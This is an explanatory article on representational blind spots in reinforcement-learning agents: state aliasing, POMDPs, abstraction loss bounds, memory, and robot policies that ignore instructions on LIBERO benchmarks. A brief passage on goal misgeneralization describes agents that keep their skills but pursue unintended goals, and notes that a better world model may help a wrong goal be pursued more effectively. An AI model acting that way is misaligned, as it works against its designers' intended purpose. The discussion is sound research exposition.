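# Blind spots in an agent's representation: how missing distinctions cause systematic errors, and how they are found and reduced

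## What a representational blind spot is

In artificial intelligence, an agent is anything that takes in information about its surroundings and chooses actions, such as a robot, a game-playing program, a driverless car or, for many purposes, a person. The agent responds to a description of the world built from a limited set of features, and that set is its representation. A representational blind spot is a set of situations in which the agent errs systematically, and usually with confidence, because its representation lacks a distinction that the right action depends on.

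*Discovering Blind Spots in Reinforcement Learning* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2018) gives the example of a car that learns to drive in a simulator with no ambulances or fire engines. The car practises turning, stopping and keeping its lane among other vehicles. When an ambulance approaches on a real road, the car should pull over but drives on, even though nothing in it has broken down. *Blind Spot Detection for Safe Sim-to-Real Transfer* (Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues, 2020) adds that the ambulance looks identical to a big white car to the agent, and driving on is the correct response to a big white car. More training in the same simulator would not help, because pulling over for a white vehicle is never the better choice there.

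### States, actions and values

The terms for stating this exactly come from reinforcement learning, the branch of machine learning in which an agent learns from rewards. At each moment the world is in some state. For a car, the state includes the positions and speeds of everything nearby, the signals and the road surface. Features are the variables that describe a state, such as the distance to the vehicle ahead. The agent takes an action, the world moves to a new state, and the agent receives a reward, a number that scores the step. A policy, written π, is the rule the agent uses to choose an action in each state it can represent.

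The agent tries to maximize its expected total reward over time, with later rewards usually counting for a little less. For example, with a discount factor of 0.99 per step, a final reward of 1 is worth 0.86 if the agent reaches it in 15 steps and 0.84 if it takes 17 (Murphy, *Reinforcement Learning*, 2024). The action value, or Q-value, written $Q^{\pi}(s,a)$, is the total the agent can expect if it takes action $a$ in state $s$ and follows policy π afterward (survey, *Causal Reinforcement Learning*, 2023). With an ambulance close behind, "keep driving" has a low action value even if the next second of driving goes smoothly, because the value includes the delay or collision that comes later.

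*Does Learning Recurrent Networks Matter in Partially Observable RL?* (2026) lists the five components of a Markov decision process: the states, the actions, the probabilities of moving from one state to another, the rewards and the discount factor. The defining assumption of a Markov decision process, called the Markov property, is that the next state depends only on the current state and action. An agent that observes the full state therefore needs no memory.

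Real agents can rarely observe the full state of their environment. In a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, the agent receives only an observation of the true state, which may omit parts of it. Kaelbling, Littman and Moore (1996), in *Reinforcement Learning: A Survey*, list three other names for this problem: incomplete perception, perceptual aliasing and hidden state. Murphy gives the example of a robot in a maze whose camera shows a door. Many places in the maze have a door, and each may call for a different move. State aliasing occurs when several different real states map to the same state in the agent's representation.

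In POMDP theory, an agent can handle aliasing by keeping a belief state, which is a probability for each state the world might be in, and updating it by Bayes' rule with every observation. Murphy notes that this gives the optimal policy in principle if the agent has a correct model of the world, though the computation is infeasible for most problems of any size. This does not help the car from the simulator, because its model has no ambulances in it and so it cannot give even a small probability to one being present. The 2020 paper models the simulator as an ordinary Markov decision process and the real world as a POMDP. On the road, the agent's input is only an observation, but the agent still applies the policy it learned in the simulator, where that input was the whole state.

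### Two definitions

The 2018 definition needs a judge. An oracle is a human or other helper that sees the true state and can judge or supply actions. An action is acceptable if its value is close enough to that of the best action that the oracle would not object; in their experiments, Ramakrishnan and colleagues set the permitted gap at some amount δ. Let $\phi$ be the mapping from real states to the agent's states, and let $A(s,a)$ equal 1 when action $a$ is unacceptable in real state $s$ and 0 otherwise. An agent state $x$ is then a blind spot if

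$$\exists\, s \ \text{ with }\ \phi(s)=x \ \text{ and }\ A(s,\pi(x))=1 .$$

In words, the agent's chosen action is unacceptable in at least one of the real states that look like $x$ to it.

A year later, Ramakrishnan, Kamar and colleagues (2019), in *Overcoming Blind Spots in the Real World*, located the blind spot in the world instead. There it is a region of real states, made up of clusters of errors that missing features cause, and every state $s$ in the region satisfies

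$$Q^{*}(s,\pi^{*}(s)) - Q^{*}(s,\pi_{a}(s)) > \varepsilon .$$

Here $\pi^{*}$ is the best policy for the real world, $Q^{*}$ gives the action values under it, and $\pi_{a}$ is the agent's policy. The inequality holds when the value of the best action exceeds that of the agent's action by more than a margin ε. Nobody knows $Q^{*}$ or $\pi^{*}$ in practice, so an engineer can only estimate whether it holds. The inequality also does not refer to representation, so an agent that perceived everything but had trained too little would satisfy it too. The 2019 paper excludes this case by assuming that the agent acts optimally in every state of its simulator and that its errors elsewhere come only from features it lacks.

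The two definitions can give very different counts. Suppose the car meets 1,000 real situations that its representation cannot tell apart, and ten of them include an ambulance. Under the 2018 definition, there is one blind spot, a single agent state that covers all 1,000 situations. Under the 2019 definition, the blind spot consists of the ten real states with an ambulance, and the other 990 are outside it. If 900 of the situations included an ambulance, the 2018 count would still be one, but the 2019 count would rise to 900.

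The difference matters when the agent has to act on its blind spots. If a car calls for human help whenever it is in the flagged agent state, it will call 1,000 times to prevent ten errors. To call only in those ten cases, it would need a feature that distinguishes them from the rest, and its current features do not. The 2019 paper assumes that such features exist, so in its ambulance example the car can perceive a great deal but has learned to ignore whatever did not matter in simulation.

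An obvious objection to the 2018 definition is that it makes almost every agent state a blind spot. The real world is far richer than any list of features, so a state such as "dry road, clear lane" covers countless real scenes. Surely at least one of them includes a patch of ice, or a child about to run out from between parked cars. One such scene is enough to meet the definition, so a warning based on it would be on almost all the time and therefore useless.

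To apply the definition, Ramakrishnan and colleagues train a classifier that gives each agent state a probability of being a blind spot. The agent treats a state as a blind spot if its probability reaches a set threshold. *Identifying artificial intelligence "blind spots"* (2019), an account of the work from MIT's computer science laboratory, CSAIL, describes the output as a kind of heat map. A state can get a high probability even if the agent acted acceptably in it nine times out of ten.

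This works as engineering, but it changes the quantity being estimated. Taken literally, the probability that at least one bad real state exists would also be close to 1 nearly everywhere. In practice, the classifier's output reflects how the oracle judged the agent's action in this state and in similar ones. The tolerance δ also helps, because a lenient oracle objects only to actions that are much worse than the best one. The problem hardly comes up in the two video games on which the 2018 paper tests the method, because each game hides a single feature from the agent. In the first, for example, the agent cannot tell good fruit from bad. Road traffic hides many more features, so identifying blind spots there would depend mostly on the choice of threshold.

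### Slips, surprises and wrong goals

Many serious mistakes are execution noise, meaning errors that an actor makes through carelessness, slow reactions or lack of practice despite representing the situation correctly. In *A Bayesian Approach to Identifying Representational Errors*, Ramakrishnan, Unhelkar and colleagues (2021) had people prepare dishes from memory in a kitchen where salt and sugar were indistinguishable. The participants made consistent errors with the salt and sugar, and they also occasionally forgot an ingredient. Reminders might stop the forgetting, but they would not help people tell salt from sugar, which would require a change to the kitchen.

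Something is a blind spot if the error recurs wherever the missing distinction matters, so rarity is also a poor guide to identifying one. Blind spots may well be rare in the data that an agent collects, which makes them harder to learn about. But a driver might handle a burst tyre correctly despite meeting one only once in a lifetime, while a self-driving car with the wrong features might get something wrong on every trip.

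Blind spots are different from novelty, the concept they are most often confused with. An agent can't find its blind spots by looking for anything that differs from its training, because most differences are irrelevant. In a highway experiment in the 2019 paper, the trees were green in the simulator and red in the world where the agent had to act. One version of the system used all the available features, without first selecting those that helped to predict human decisions. It treated the red trees as a sign of danger and, because they were everywhere, gave the human control the whole time. Looking for novelty can also miss a real blind spot, which is worse. If an agent represents an ambulance as a "big white car", the ambulance is indistinguishable from familiar training cases. As Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out in the 2020 paper, detecting an outlier requires the features that distinguish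 it, and the agent lacks those features.

A blind spot also differs from a wrong goal. *Goal Misgeneralization in Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2021) describes agents that keep their skills in a new setting but pursue something other than what their designers intended. One agent still solved the levels of its game competently, but its goal of collecting the coin did not carry over. *Goal Misgeneralization* (2022) adds the condition that the system must be capable of achieving the intended goal in the new setting. A car that cannot tell ambulances from vans does not meet this condition, because it cannot give way to ambulances whatever its goals are.

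*The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) considers an agent that plans with a model of how the world changes. A better model probably helps if the agent is merely incompetent outside its training, but if its goal is wrong, a better model may let it pursue that goal more effectively. The two faults can also occur together. *Uncovering Systemic and Environment Errors in Autonomous Systems Using Differential Testing* (2025) creates three versions of a simulated task. The first removes the agent's lidar readings of the terrain ahead, the second omits the reward's penalty for failing to stay upright, and the third does both.

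Representational blind spots stem from a missing distinction, but the border between them and other errors is not perfectly sharp. The 2021 paper on misgeneralization compares wrong goals to image classifiers' reliance on unreliable features, and an agent that could sense the coin but learned to disregard it would be hard to classify. The 2020 paper calls errors from a wrong model of rewards another type of blind spot.

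### Why confidence gives no warning

The agent will be as confident around an ambulance as it is around a white van. Let $s_1$ be a real scene with a white van and $s_2$ the same scene with an ambulance instead, and suppose both map to the agent state $x$. Any confidence score that the agent computes from its representation is a function of $x$, so it takes the same value in both scenes. That value is high because the agent encountered $x$ many times in training and did well.

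*Identifying Unknown Unknowns in the Open World* (Lakkaraju, Kamar and colleagues, 2016) distinguishes known unknowns, which are cases a model gets wrong with low confidence, from unknown unknowns, which it gets wrong with high confidence. The paper's example is an image classifier whose training pictures show only black dogs and only white or brown cats. Colour alone separates the two classes perfectly, so the classifier may come to rely on it, even though nose shape and whiskers are also available as features. If it does, it will label a white dog a cat with high confidence. A method that checks only low-confidence cases will miss this error.

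Li, Lu and colleagues (2025) measured the effect in *Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions*. They trained an image classifier on aeroplanes, cats and trucks, then showed it dogs and checked whether a standard detector, which measures how far an image's features lie from those seen in training, would identify the dogs as foreign. The detector scored 0.537 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The classifier had never needed to tell dogs from cats, so its features for the two overlapped. Using the classifier's confidence instead doesn't avoid the problem, because the classifier computes its confidence from the same features. For larger networks and harder sets of foreign images, they also trained a linear classifier on the features of both familiar and foreign images, and it still could not cleanly separate the two, even though a real detector would not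 have the foreign images to train on.

So the warning has to come from another source, usually an oracle. It can generalise to cases the oracle hasn't judged only if the agent's errors correlate with something the agent does register. For example, ambulances might tend to be a certain size and colour. Lakkaraju and colleagues make the same assumption for classifiers, and say that without informative features no learning algorithm would do better than blind search.

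An agent can lack a distinction for three reasons. The feature may be absent because the training world never contained it or the agent has no sensor for it. The agent may be able to sense the feature but have learned to ignore it, as the classifier did with the dog's nose and whiskers. Or the agent may have too little capacity to keep the distinction. Murphy pictures a small agent in a big world. Such an agent may compress each camera image into a short code before choosing an action, and the policy cannot use whatever the code leaves out.

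## Why merging different situations forces errors

Whatever the reason for a missing distinction, the agent has one state where the world has several, so its policy treats them all the same. For example, when an ambulance or a white van comes up behind the car that cannot tell them apart, the car can drive on or pull over. Driving on earns +1 if the vehicle is a van and −100 if it is an ambulance. Pulling over earns −1 for a van, because it wastes a little time, and +1 for an ambulance. These numbers are invented, and only the size of the penalty for blocking an ambulance matters much.

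Let $p$ be the share of such encounters in which the vehicle is an ambulance. The expected rewards are

$$\text{drive on: } (1-p)\cdot 1 + p\cdot(-100) = 1-101p, \qquad \text{pull over: } (1-p)\cdot(-1) + p\cdot 1 = -1+2p .$$

They are equal at $p = 2/103$, or about 1.9%. The better blind choice is to drive on when $p$ is lower and to pull over when it is higher.

| Share of ambulances | Drive on | Pull over | Agent that can tell them apart |
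|---|---|---|---|
| 0% (the simulator) | 1.00 | −1.00 | 1.00 |
| 1% | −0.01 | −0.98 | 1.00 |
| 1.94% (the switch) | −0.96 | −0.96 | 1.00 |
| 5% | −4.05 | −0.90 | 1.00 |

Further training in the simulator would change nothing. Suppose engineers instead retrain the car on roads where 5% of the white vehicles are ambulances. Before retraining, the car blocks 50 ambulances in every 1,000 encounters, for a total reward of −4,050. Afterwards it pulls over every time, needlessly for 950 vans, and the total is −900. The retraining is worth doing, but it replaces one systematic error with another that is 19 times as common. If only 1% of the white vehicles were ambulances, the car would learn that white vehicles are less rewarding than they were in the simulator, but it would still block all ten ambulances in every 1,000 encounters.

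More data gives the car a better estimate of $p$, which helps it pick the better column, but doesn't narrow the gap between that column and the last one. The gap is $101p$ below the switch and $2-2p$ above it, so it is widest at the switch, at 1.96 per encounter. Ramakrishnan and colleagues conclude that changing the policy for a merged state can itself be dangerous, so they have the agent ask for help there instead, although asking also has a drawback.

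### What a learner makes of a merged state

Merging situations can do damage even when, unlike the van and the ambulance, they call for the same action. *Learning to Perceive and Act by Trial and Error* (Whitehead and Ballard, 1991) introduced the term perceptual aliasing for merged states and showed the problem on a chain of eight positions, seven numbered 0 to 6 and a goal at the end. The agent can step left or right, and it receives a reward of 5,000 for reaching the goal. Stepping right is best everywhere. With a discount factor of 0.8, the value of stepping right is 2,048 at position 2, five steps from the goal, and 4,000 at position 5, two steps away. The agent cannot tell these two positions apart.

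The agent learns by Q-learning, a standard method that keeps an estimate of every action value and, after each step, moves it towards the reward just received plus the discounted value of the next state. For the merged state, the estimate ends up between 2,048 and 4,000. From position 3, a step right leads to position 4, whose estimated value is only 0.8 times that of the merged state, because the merged state comes next. A step left leads directly into the merged state, so left looks better, and the agent walks back to position 2, away from the goal. Even an agent that starts with the optimal policy abandons it. Once the agent rarely reaches position 5, the merged estimate falls, stepping right looks best again, and the cycle restarts. Whitehead and Ballard found that the agent never settles on a policy.

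Q-learning converges if the agent's behaviour during learning stays fixed and keeps trying every action. Singh, Jaakkola and Jordan (1994) proved this in *Learning Without State-Estimation in Partially Observable Markovian Decision Processes*, and showed that the learned values are averages over the hidden states, each weighted by how often the agent was in that state when it got that observation and took that action. The result therefore depends on how the agent behaved while learning, which is not the case in an ordinary Markov decision process. *Learning Suffers More Than the Policy Class Under Partial Observability* (2026) cites a 2002 proof by Perkins and Pendrith as an early sign that convergence does not guarantee a good solution under aliasing, so a flat learning curve is not evidence that the policy is good.

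Singh and colleagues also showed how large the loss can be, and that choosing actions by coin toss can reduce it. Their example has two states that give the same observation, and two actions, A and B. In the first state, A gives a reward of $R$ and moves the world to the second state, while B gives $-R$ and leaves the world where it is. In the second state, the effects of A and B are swapped, so B gives $R$ and moves the world back to the first state.

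Let $R$ be 1 and the discount factor $\gamma$ be 0.9. An agent that can see the state collects 1 at every step, for a total of 10. An agent that always takes the same action collects at most one reward and then gets stuck, for a total of at best −8. In general, merging the states lowers this agent's best total by $2\gamma R/(1-\gamma)$, which grows without limit as $R$ grows. An agent that tosses a fair coin at each step averages zero, because half its choices are wrong but it never stays stuck for long. An agent that alternates between A and B collects at least 8, but it has to remember its last action.

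The coin helps here because the agent meets the merged state repeatedly and its action determines which of the two real states comes next. Neither condition holds for the car. If the car drives on with some probability and otherwise pulls over, its expected reward is a weighted average of the two blind columns in the table, so it can't exceed the better one.

Merging states can also leave an agent without a policy that is best from every state, which an ordinary Markov decision process has. Singh and colleagues built an example in which the action that suits one of two merged states is wrong for the other. An engineer then has to decide how much weight to give each situation. In the car's case $p$ supplies the weights, so the same car may need a different policy in a city with more ambulances. Finding a good policy can also be hard. Policies without memory do fairly well in many partially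 observable tasks, according to *Learning Policies with External Memory*, but finding the best one is NP-hard, which means that no known method is fast in every case.

### Which merges are harmless

An agent has to merge situations because it can't rely on exact repeats. A car, for example, never meets exactly the same arrangement of traffic twice. Whitehead and Ballard call this merging, or aliasing, "a blessing or a curse", depending on what it groups together. They count a merge as harmless only if the situations share a best action and that action has the same value in all of them.

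Li, Walsh and Littman compared several such conditions in 2006. *Transferring State Abstractions Between MDPs* (Walsh, Li and Littman) restates their results, which cover planning (computing a policy from a known model of the merged states) and Q-learning.

| What the merged states share | Planning | Q-learning |
|---|---|---|
| Rewards and transition probabilities | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
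| Action values under every policy | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| Action values under the best policy | Optimal policy | Converges to an optimal policy |
| The best action and its value | Optimal policy | May not converge, but the policy it yields is optimal |
| The best action only | Can be suboptimal | Can converge to a suboptimal policy |

Positions 2 and 5 in the chain belong in the last row. The van and the ambulance do not fit any row, because even their best actions differ.

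Each row describes states within one world, so a merge that is harmless in training can cause serious errors afterwards. In a simulator without ambulances, treating all big white vehicles alike could satisfy even the strictest condition. Walsh and colleagues propose a procedure that solves a set of source tasks, finds the variables that mattered in at least one of them, and keeps only those for a new task. They warn that it may keep too few variables if there are few source tasks or if the new task is of a rare kind. Run on a hundred simulated towns with no ambulances, the procedure would discard the markings that identify an ambulance.

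Exact agreement between situations is rare, so it matters how much an approximate merge costs. Abel, Hershkowitz and Littman (2017), in *Near Optimal Behavior via Approximate State Abstraction*, bound the loss for states whose action values under the best policy differ by at most $\varepsilon$ for every action. At every real state $s$,

$$V^{*}(s) - V^{\pi_{\phi}}(s) \le \frac{2\varepsilon}{(1-\gamma)^2} ,$$

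where $V^{*}$ is the value of acting optimally and $V^{\pi_\phi}$ is the value of following the policy that is best for the merged states. The result assumes finitely many states and rewards between 0 and 1. It also assumes that the agent has solved the merged problem exactly, with each merged state's rewards and transitions a weighted average of those of its members.

The proof has three steps. Averaging keeps the merged action values within $\varepsilon/(1-\gamma)$ of the true ones. The action that looks best in the merged problem is therefore worse than the true best by at most twice that amount. The agent may repeat the mistake at every time step, which can multiply the loss by up to another $1/(1-\gamma)$.

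No policy can earn more than $1/(1-\gamma)$ in total, so the bound is empty once $\varepsilon$ reaches $(1-\gamma)/2$. At the discount factor of 0.95 that Abel and colleagues used in their experiments, that threshold is 0.025. The car's rewards span 101 points, and after rescaling to the range from 0 to 1, driving on earns 1 with a van and 0 with an ambulance. So $\varepsilon$ is 1 for a single encounter, and the bound is empty at any discount factor. The rarity of ambulances does not change this, because the guarantee covers each real state separately and $\varepsilon$ has to cover the worst pair.

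The bound is a worst case, and Abel and colleagues found that the actual loss depends a lot on the task. In a random world of 100 states with many near-optimal policies, performance declined smoothly as they merged more states. In a small simulated taxi task with 626 states, merging did not reduce performance until $\varepsilon$ reached about 0.025, and then performance collapsed. They attribute the collapse to the task's single goal, because the agent could not earn any reward without the information needed to deliver the passenger. An engineer who gradually simplifies a representation may therefore see no decline until a merge removes a distinction the agent needs to complete the task.

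### Training in one world and acting in another

The bound of Abel and colleagues compares merged states with real ones in the same world. *Smaller Abstract State Spaces Enable Cross-Scale Generalization in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) also lets conditions change between training and testing, and splits the error in the agent's predicted rewards into two parts. The out-of-distribution error is the difference between a merged state's reward in training and its average reward in testing. The abstraction error is the difference between that test average and the rewards of the individual real states.

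Both errors can be calculated for the car at $p = 1\%$. The reward for driving on is 1 in the simulator and averages −0.01 on the road, so the out-of-distribution error is 1.01. The road average is 1.01 too low for the 99% of encounters that involve vans and 99.99 too high for the 1% that involve ambulances. The average of these two differences, weighted by how often they occur, is the abstraction error, about 2.00. Training on road data removes the out-of-distribution error but doesn't change the abstraction error.

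*When Policies Cannot Be Retrained* (2026) bounds how much a policy's return can change between training and deployment, but the theorem assumes that both share one set of states, and a missing feature breaks that assumption. If the states are shared and the transition probabilities from every state change by at most $\varepsilon_P$, measured as the largest change in the probability of any event, the return of any policy changes by at most $2\gamma R_{\max}\varepsilon_P/(1-\gamma)^2$, where $R_{\max}$ is the largest reward or penalty.

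An engineer would gain little even by ignoring this and treating the merged state as real. If driving on now leads to a penalty of 100 in 1% of cases, and the discount factor is 0.9, the return could change by up to 180, while a car that earned 1 at every step in the simulator had a return of 10.

A simulator that does contain ambulances would be more useful. *Memoryless Policy Iteration for Episodic POMDPs* (2025) considers robots that train in a simulator with access to the full state, such as the forces at each contact, but then have to act on partial observations. A method can use this training data to estimate how probable each real state is, given an observation. If the simulator has ambulances in realistic numbers, the car could estimate $p$ this way before it drives on a road. It would then start with the better of its two blind policies, but would still earn less than 1.

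### What memory can restore

*Reinforcement Learning with Perceptual Aliasing* (1992) gives the example of a robot that can only see forward. Whether it should back up depends on whether there is a battery charger behind it, which it cannot tell from its current view. It can act correctly if it remembers passing the charger a moment ago.

*Towards Safe World Models* (2026) lists missing information, compressed information, and failure to combine earlier observations correctly as causes of aliasing. More memory is an obvious remedy for the third cause. When the current observation lacks the information needed to tell situations apart, memory helps only if an earlier observation contained it.

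Two results from 2026 prove that some tasks require memory. *What Capable Agents Must Know* (2026) considers two histories that end in the same observation, and a bet that is likely to win after one and lose after the other. A policy whose memory is the same after both histories must treat the bet the same way, so it must choose wrongly after at least one of them. Yamin, Deka and colleagues (2026), in *What Must Generalist Agents Remember?*, prove something similar for whole environments. If two environments look alike at some point but require incompatible actions there, any policy that is close to optimal in both must reach that point with different memories.

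Neither result implies that memory is enough. Memory can separate two situations only if the agent earlier registered something that differed between them, such as a siren ten seconds ago or other drivers pulling over. If the car has no feature for sirens, and the ambulance has looked like a white van from the moment it appeared, the two histories are identical and a perfect record of them helps no more than the latest camera frame. The penalty of −100 does reveal the ambulance, but it comes after the choice and doesn't help the car identify the next white vehicle. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) acknowledges that some worlds are so hard to observe that an agent might never be able to tell where it is.

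An agent can also seek out the observation it lacks. Whitehead and Ballard designed a system that rearranges blocks and views them through two markers, each of which registers the features of one block at a time. Before each move, the system shifts one marker four times to collect other views of the same scene, then acts on the view with the highest estimated value. Views that merge different scenes will eventually have estimates that are too high, so the system resets an estimate to zero whenever it exceeds what the next step delivers. This method requires a world without chance events, and every real state must have at least one view that represents it properly. The car could also look at the white vehicle again, but it would learn nothing new if no view gave it a feature that separates ambulances from vans.

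### Partial observability with everything in view

In all these cases, the agent's observations leave out something about the world. Ghosh, Rahme and colleagues (2021), in *Why Generalization in RL is Difficult*, argue that an agent can face the same problem even when it observes the full state. It doesn't know which world it is in, because it has trained in only a few.

One example is a robot zookeeper that has to find the otters. It can peek through the windows of every enclosure, which works 95% of the time in any zoo, or read a hand-drawn map that unambiguously marks the right enclosure. In the training zoos, reading the map is better because the robot can learn to read those few maps perfectly. But it may misread the map in a new zoo, and if it reads fewer than 95% of new maps correctly, it would do better to peek.

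Ghosh and colleagues formalise this as an epistemic POMDP, where "epistemic" means that the uncertainty comes from the agent's limited knowledge. The training data $\mathcal{D}$ are compatible with many possible worlds $\mathcal{M}$, some more probable than others. Each episode begins with a random draw of one of these worlds. The agent sees the full state within that world but not which world it is. They prove that the expected return of a policy $\pi$ in new conditions equals its return in this POMDP:

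$$J_{\mathcal{M}^{\text{po}}}(\pi) = \mathbb{E}_{\mathcal{M}\sim P(\mathcal{M})}\left[J_{\mathcal{M}}(\pi)\mid \mathcal{D}\right].$$

The best policy for new conditions therefore has the properties of a good POMDP policy. It generally uses memory, because events during an episode are evidence about which world the agent is in. The best memoryless policy may have to randomise.

One experiment tested this with pictures of clothing. The agent guessed what each picture showed until it was right, losing a point for each wrong guess. A standard algorithm learned to give one fixed answer per picture, so when that answer was wrong for a new picture, the agent repeated it at every step. A version that ruled out each wrong guess before trying another scored the same in training but did better on new pictures.

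Suppose a picture shows a shirt with probability 0.64 and a coat with probability 0.36, and an agent must guess until it is right. An agent that always answers "shirt" never finishes in 36% of cases. An agent that remembers its guesses can try "shirt" first and then "coat", which averages 0.36 wrong guesses. An agent without memory does best by guessing "shirt" and "coat" at random in the ratio 0.8 to 0.6, the square roots of their probabilities, and it makes 0.96 wrong guesses on average.

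Adding the same amount of randomness everywhere does not make up for a missing distinction. An agent should follow the route it knows in a maze like those it trained in, but it may do better to explore at random in an unfamiliar one. Ghosh and colleagues prove that methods ignoring this difference can do arbitrarily badly.

Their method, LEEP, trains four policies on overlapping samples of the training levels and penalises each for departing from a combined policy, which gives weight to any action that at least one of the four favours. After training on 200 levels of each of four games with randomly generated levels, LEEP scored higher on new levels than PPO, a standard algorithm, in three games and matched it in the fourth. When PPO trained on only 50 levels of a maze game, its score on new levels fell as training went on and ended below that of the random policy it had started from. Extra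 training on too few levels made the agent worse, whereas in the car example extra simulator training merely fails to help.

The epistemic POMDP's value for representational blind spots is less clear. The equation holds only if the real world is drawn from the set of worlds the agent's designers allowed for. If that set varies the road layout and the weather but never includes an ambulance, the resulting policy will be cautious about junctions and rain but will still drive on when an ambulance comes up behind. The theory also assumes that the agent observes the full state. A car that has trained with a few ambulances and can detect their markings might learn to slow down when it is unsure what is behind it. Without a feature for the markings, it could not limit that caution to ambulances.

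## Features the agent ignores and distinctions it has no room for

A self-driving car can learn to ignore an ambulance's markings even though its camera registers them. Ramakrishnan and colleagues assume this kind of blind spot in their 2019 paper, whereas in their 2018 fruit game the agent's input lacked the relevant feature altogether.

If the agent's input lacks a feature, an engineer has to add a sensor or some other input. If the agent receives the feature but has learned to ignore it, new training data in which the feature matters may be enough, such as demonstrations by a driver who pulls over for ambulances.

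### How training removes a feature

Suppose the car scores each action with a weighted sum of features, one of which is 1 for a vehicle with emergency markings and 0 for any other. Under the usual learning rule, each step changes a weight in proportion to the value of its feature. In a simulator without ambulances, that value is always 0, so the weight never changes. If the weight started at 0, the markings won't affect the car's choices on real roads either. A neural network's weights usually start at small random values, so the markings might affect its choices, but arbitrarily.

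A feature can also vary throughout training and still have little influence on the agent. Tree colour, for example, may vary without predicting anything. Even a mostly redundant feature can be ignored when it is predictive. Ramakrishnan and colleagues point out that an agent with a proximity sensor may ignore a camera-based car detector because the sensor already supplies similar information.

The feature doesn't even have to be useless in training. It is enough that it is nearly useless, as a short derivation in *APT* (2026) shows for robots that learn by imitating demonstrations. The robot receives an image $v$ and an instruction $\ell$, and it learns to predict the demonstrated action. Let $H(\ell\mid v)$ be the uncertainty that remains about the instruction once the robot has seen the image, and suppose it is at most $\varepsilon$. Then the lowest achievable training losses satisfy

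$$L_{\text{image and instruction}} \;\le\; L_{\text{image only}} \;\le\; L_{\text{image and instruction}} + \varepsilon .$$

Once the scene is known, an instruction can add no more information about the action than the uncertainty that remains about the instruction. If a scene comes with one instruction in 99% of demonstrations and another in 1%, that uncertainty is 0.08 bits. A policy that ignores the instruction therefore loses at most 0.08 bits on average, but it carries out the wrong task every time someone makes the rarer request.

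The inequality shows that a policy loses little by taking the shortcut, but not that training will find it. *APT* argues that gradient descent favours the image-only solution because it is simpler. This is plausible, but only experiments can show whether real robot policies behave this way.

### Robot policies that follow the scene

Vision-language-action models are robot policies that turn camera images and a written instruction into arm movements. Many developers test them on LIBERO, a collection of simulated tabletop tasks with 50 human demonstrations each. The standard test has four suites of ten tasks, named Spatial, Object, Goal and Long, and good models complete well over 90% of the episodes.

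*LangForce* (Lian, Yu and colleagues, 2026) trained a model on all four suites without showing it any instructions and compared it with the same model trained normally.

| Suite | Success with instructions | Success with images only |
|---|---|---|
| Spatial | 97.8% | 90.2% |
| Object | 98.8% | 99.6% |
| Long | 92.0% | 86.0% |
| Goal | 97.4% | 9.8% |

In the first three suites, each scene belongs to one task, so a policy can identify the task from the scene alone. In the Goal suite, several tasks share the same scene, and a policy that relies on the scene alone succeeds only about as often as if it guessed among ten tasks. High scores on the first three suites are therefore no evidence that a policy uses its instructions.

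Two benchmarks from 2025 tested whether policies trained with instructions take the shortcut. *LIBERO-PRO* (Zhou, Xu and colleagues, 2025) changed the appearance and positions of objects, the wording of the instruction, the task and the surroundings. One task was to pick up a bottle of salad dressing and put it in a basket. When alphabet soup replaced the bottle, the arm picked up the soup. When the bottle was removed, the arm closed on the empty spot where the bottle usually stood. An instruction made of random letters produced almost the same movement as the real one. The three models in the main test, OpenVLA, π0 and π0.5, scored above 90% on standard LIBERO and close to zero in most tests that moved the objects or changed the task. The largest exception was π0.5, which scored 38% on the Goal suite when objects were moved.

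Fei, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *LIBERO-Plus*, varied seven factors one at a time across ten models. Three of the models show the range of results (success in %):

| Change | OpenVLA-OFT | π0 | UniVLA |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 97.1 | 94.2 | 95.2 |
| Camera viewpoint | 59.7 | 15.8 | 4.3 |
| Robot's starting pose | 37.2 | 6.6 | 50.3 |
| Wording of the instruction | 81.5 | 61.0 | 71.8 |
| Lighting | 85.8 | 79.6 | 59.1 |
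| Background | 92.4 | 78.5 | 80.0 |
| Image noise | 76.7 | 79.4 | 25.3 |
| Object layout | 77.1 | 70.4 | 34.3 |

The moderate losses from rewording are not good evidence of language skill, since OpenVLA-OFT did about as well on the Object suite with a blank instruction as with the original one. When Fei and colleagues changed both the goal and the instruction to another object in the scene, success dropped almost to zero, and the arm tended to fetch the old object. Changes of layout show a similar pattern. Several models tolerated extra objects on the table but failed when the target had moved, so they had probably learned the target's location more than how to recognize it.

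The camera results instead come from missing training data. After further training on more than 20,000 varied demonstrations, a version of OpenVLA-OFT raised its success rate under changed viewpoints from 55.6% to 92.8%. With an unfamiliar starting pose, the same training raised success only from 21.7% to 30.3%, so the cause of that weakness is less clear.

The near-zero scores for changed tasks in LIBERO-PRO are weak evidence that policies ignore language, because the policies may have been given the wrong instruction. *RageVLA* (Singh and Kanjilal, 2026) found that the benchmark's loader takes the instruction from a file name that stays the same when the task changes. With the usual test code, the robot receives the old instruction and then fails because it doesn't meet the new goal. The paper cites a re-evaluation in which π0.5 scored 26% when given the new instruction, against 1% on the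 public leaderboard. Nobody has established which instruction each leaderboard entry used.

Better evidence comes from experiments in which researchers controlled the instruction. In *Encoded but Not in Control*, Jiang, Cao and colleagues (2026) asked four policies for a different object that was in view and within reach. In simulation, 86.5% to 98.3% of attempts still went to the old target, and at most 13.0% went to the new one. On real robots, π0.5 completed the new request in 5.8% of trials and NVIDIA's GR00T N1.7 in 3.3%. Replacing the instruction with random sentences cut success to 4% to 12% on the Goal suite but left it at 49% to 87% on the Object suite, as the image-only experiment predicts. *When Vision Overrides Language* (2026) also found that grasps with no instruction still cluster around the object from the training task.

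The words in an instruction can disrupt a policy even when it barely uses their meaning. *LIBERO-MOR* (Chen, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested seven policies under 22 kinds of disturbance, and average success fell from 79–97% to 40–63%. Much of that fall is weak evidence about representation, because a blocked camera or a delayed command would hamper any agent. The results for language are more informative. OpenVLA-OFT kept about two thirds of its success under other changes to the instruction, but only 0.4% when the instruction contained distracting text.

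### Information that is present but outweighed

Jiang and colleagues also trained simple classifiers, known as probes, on the internal signals of two of the policies, and the probes identified the newly requested object almost perfectly. The probes read the part of the network that processes the instruction, and the instruction contains the object's name. Their success therefore shows that the network retains the name, but not whether it connects the name to a position in the image.

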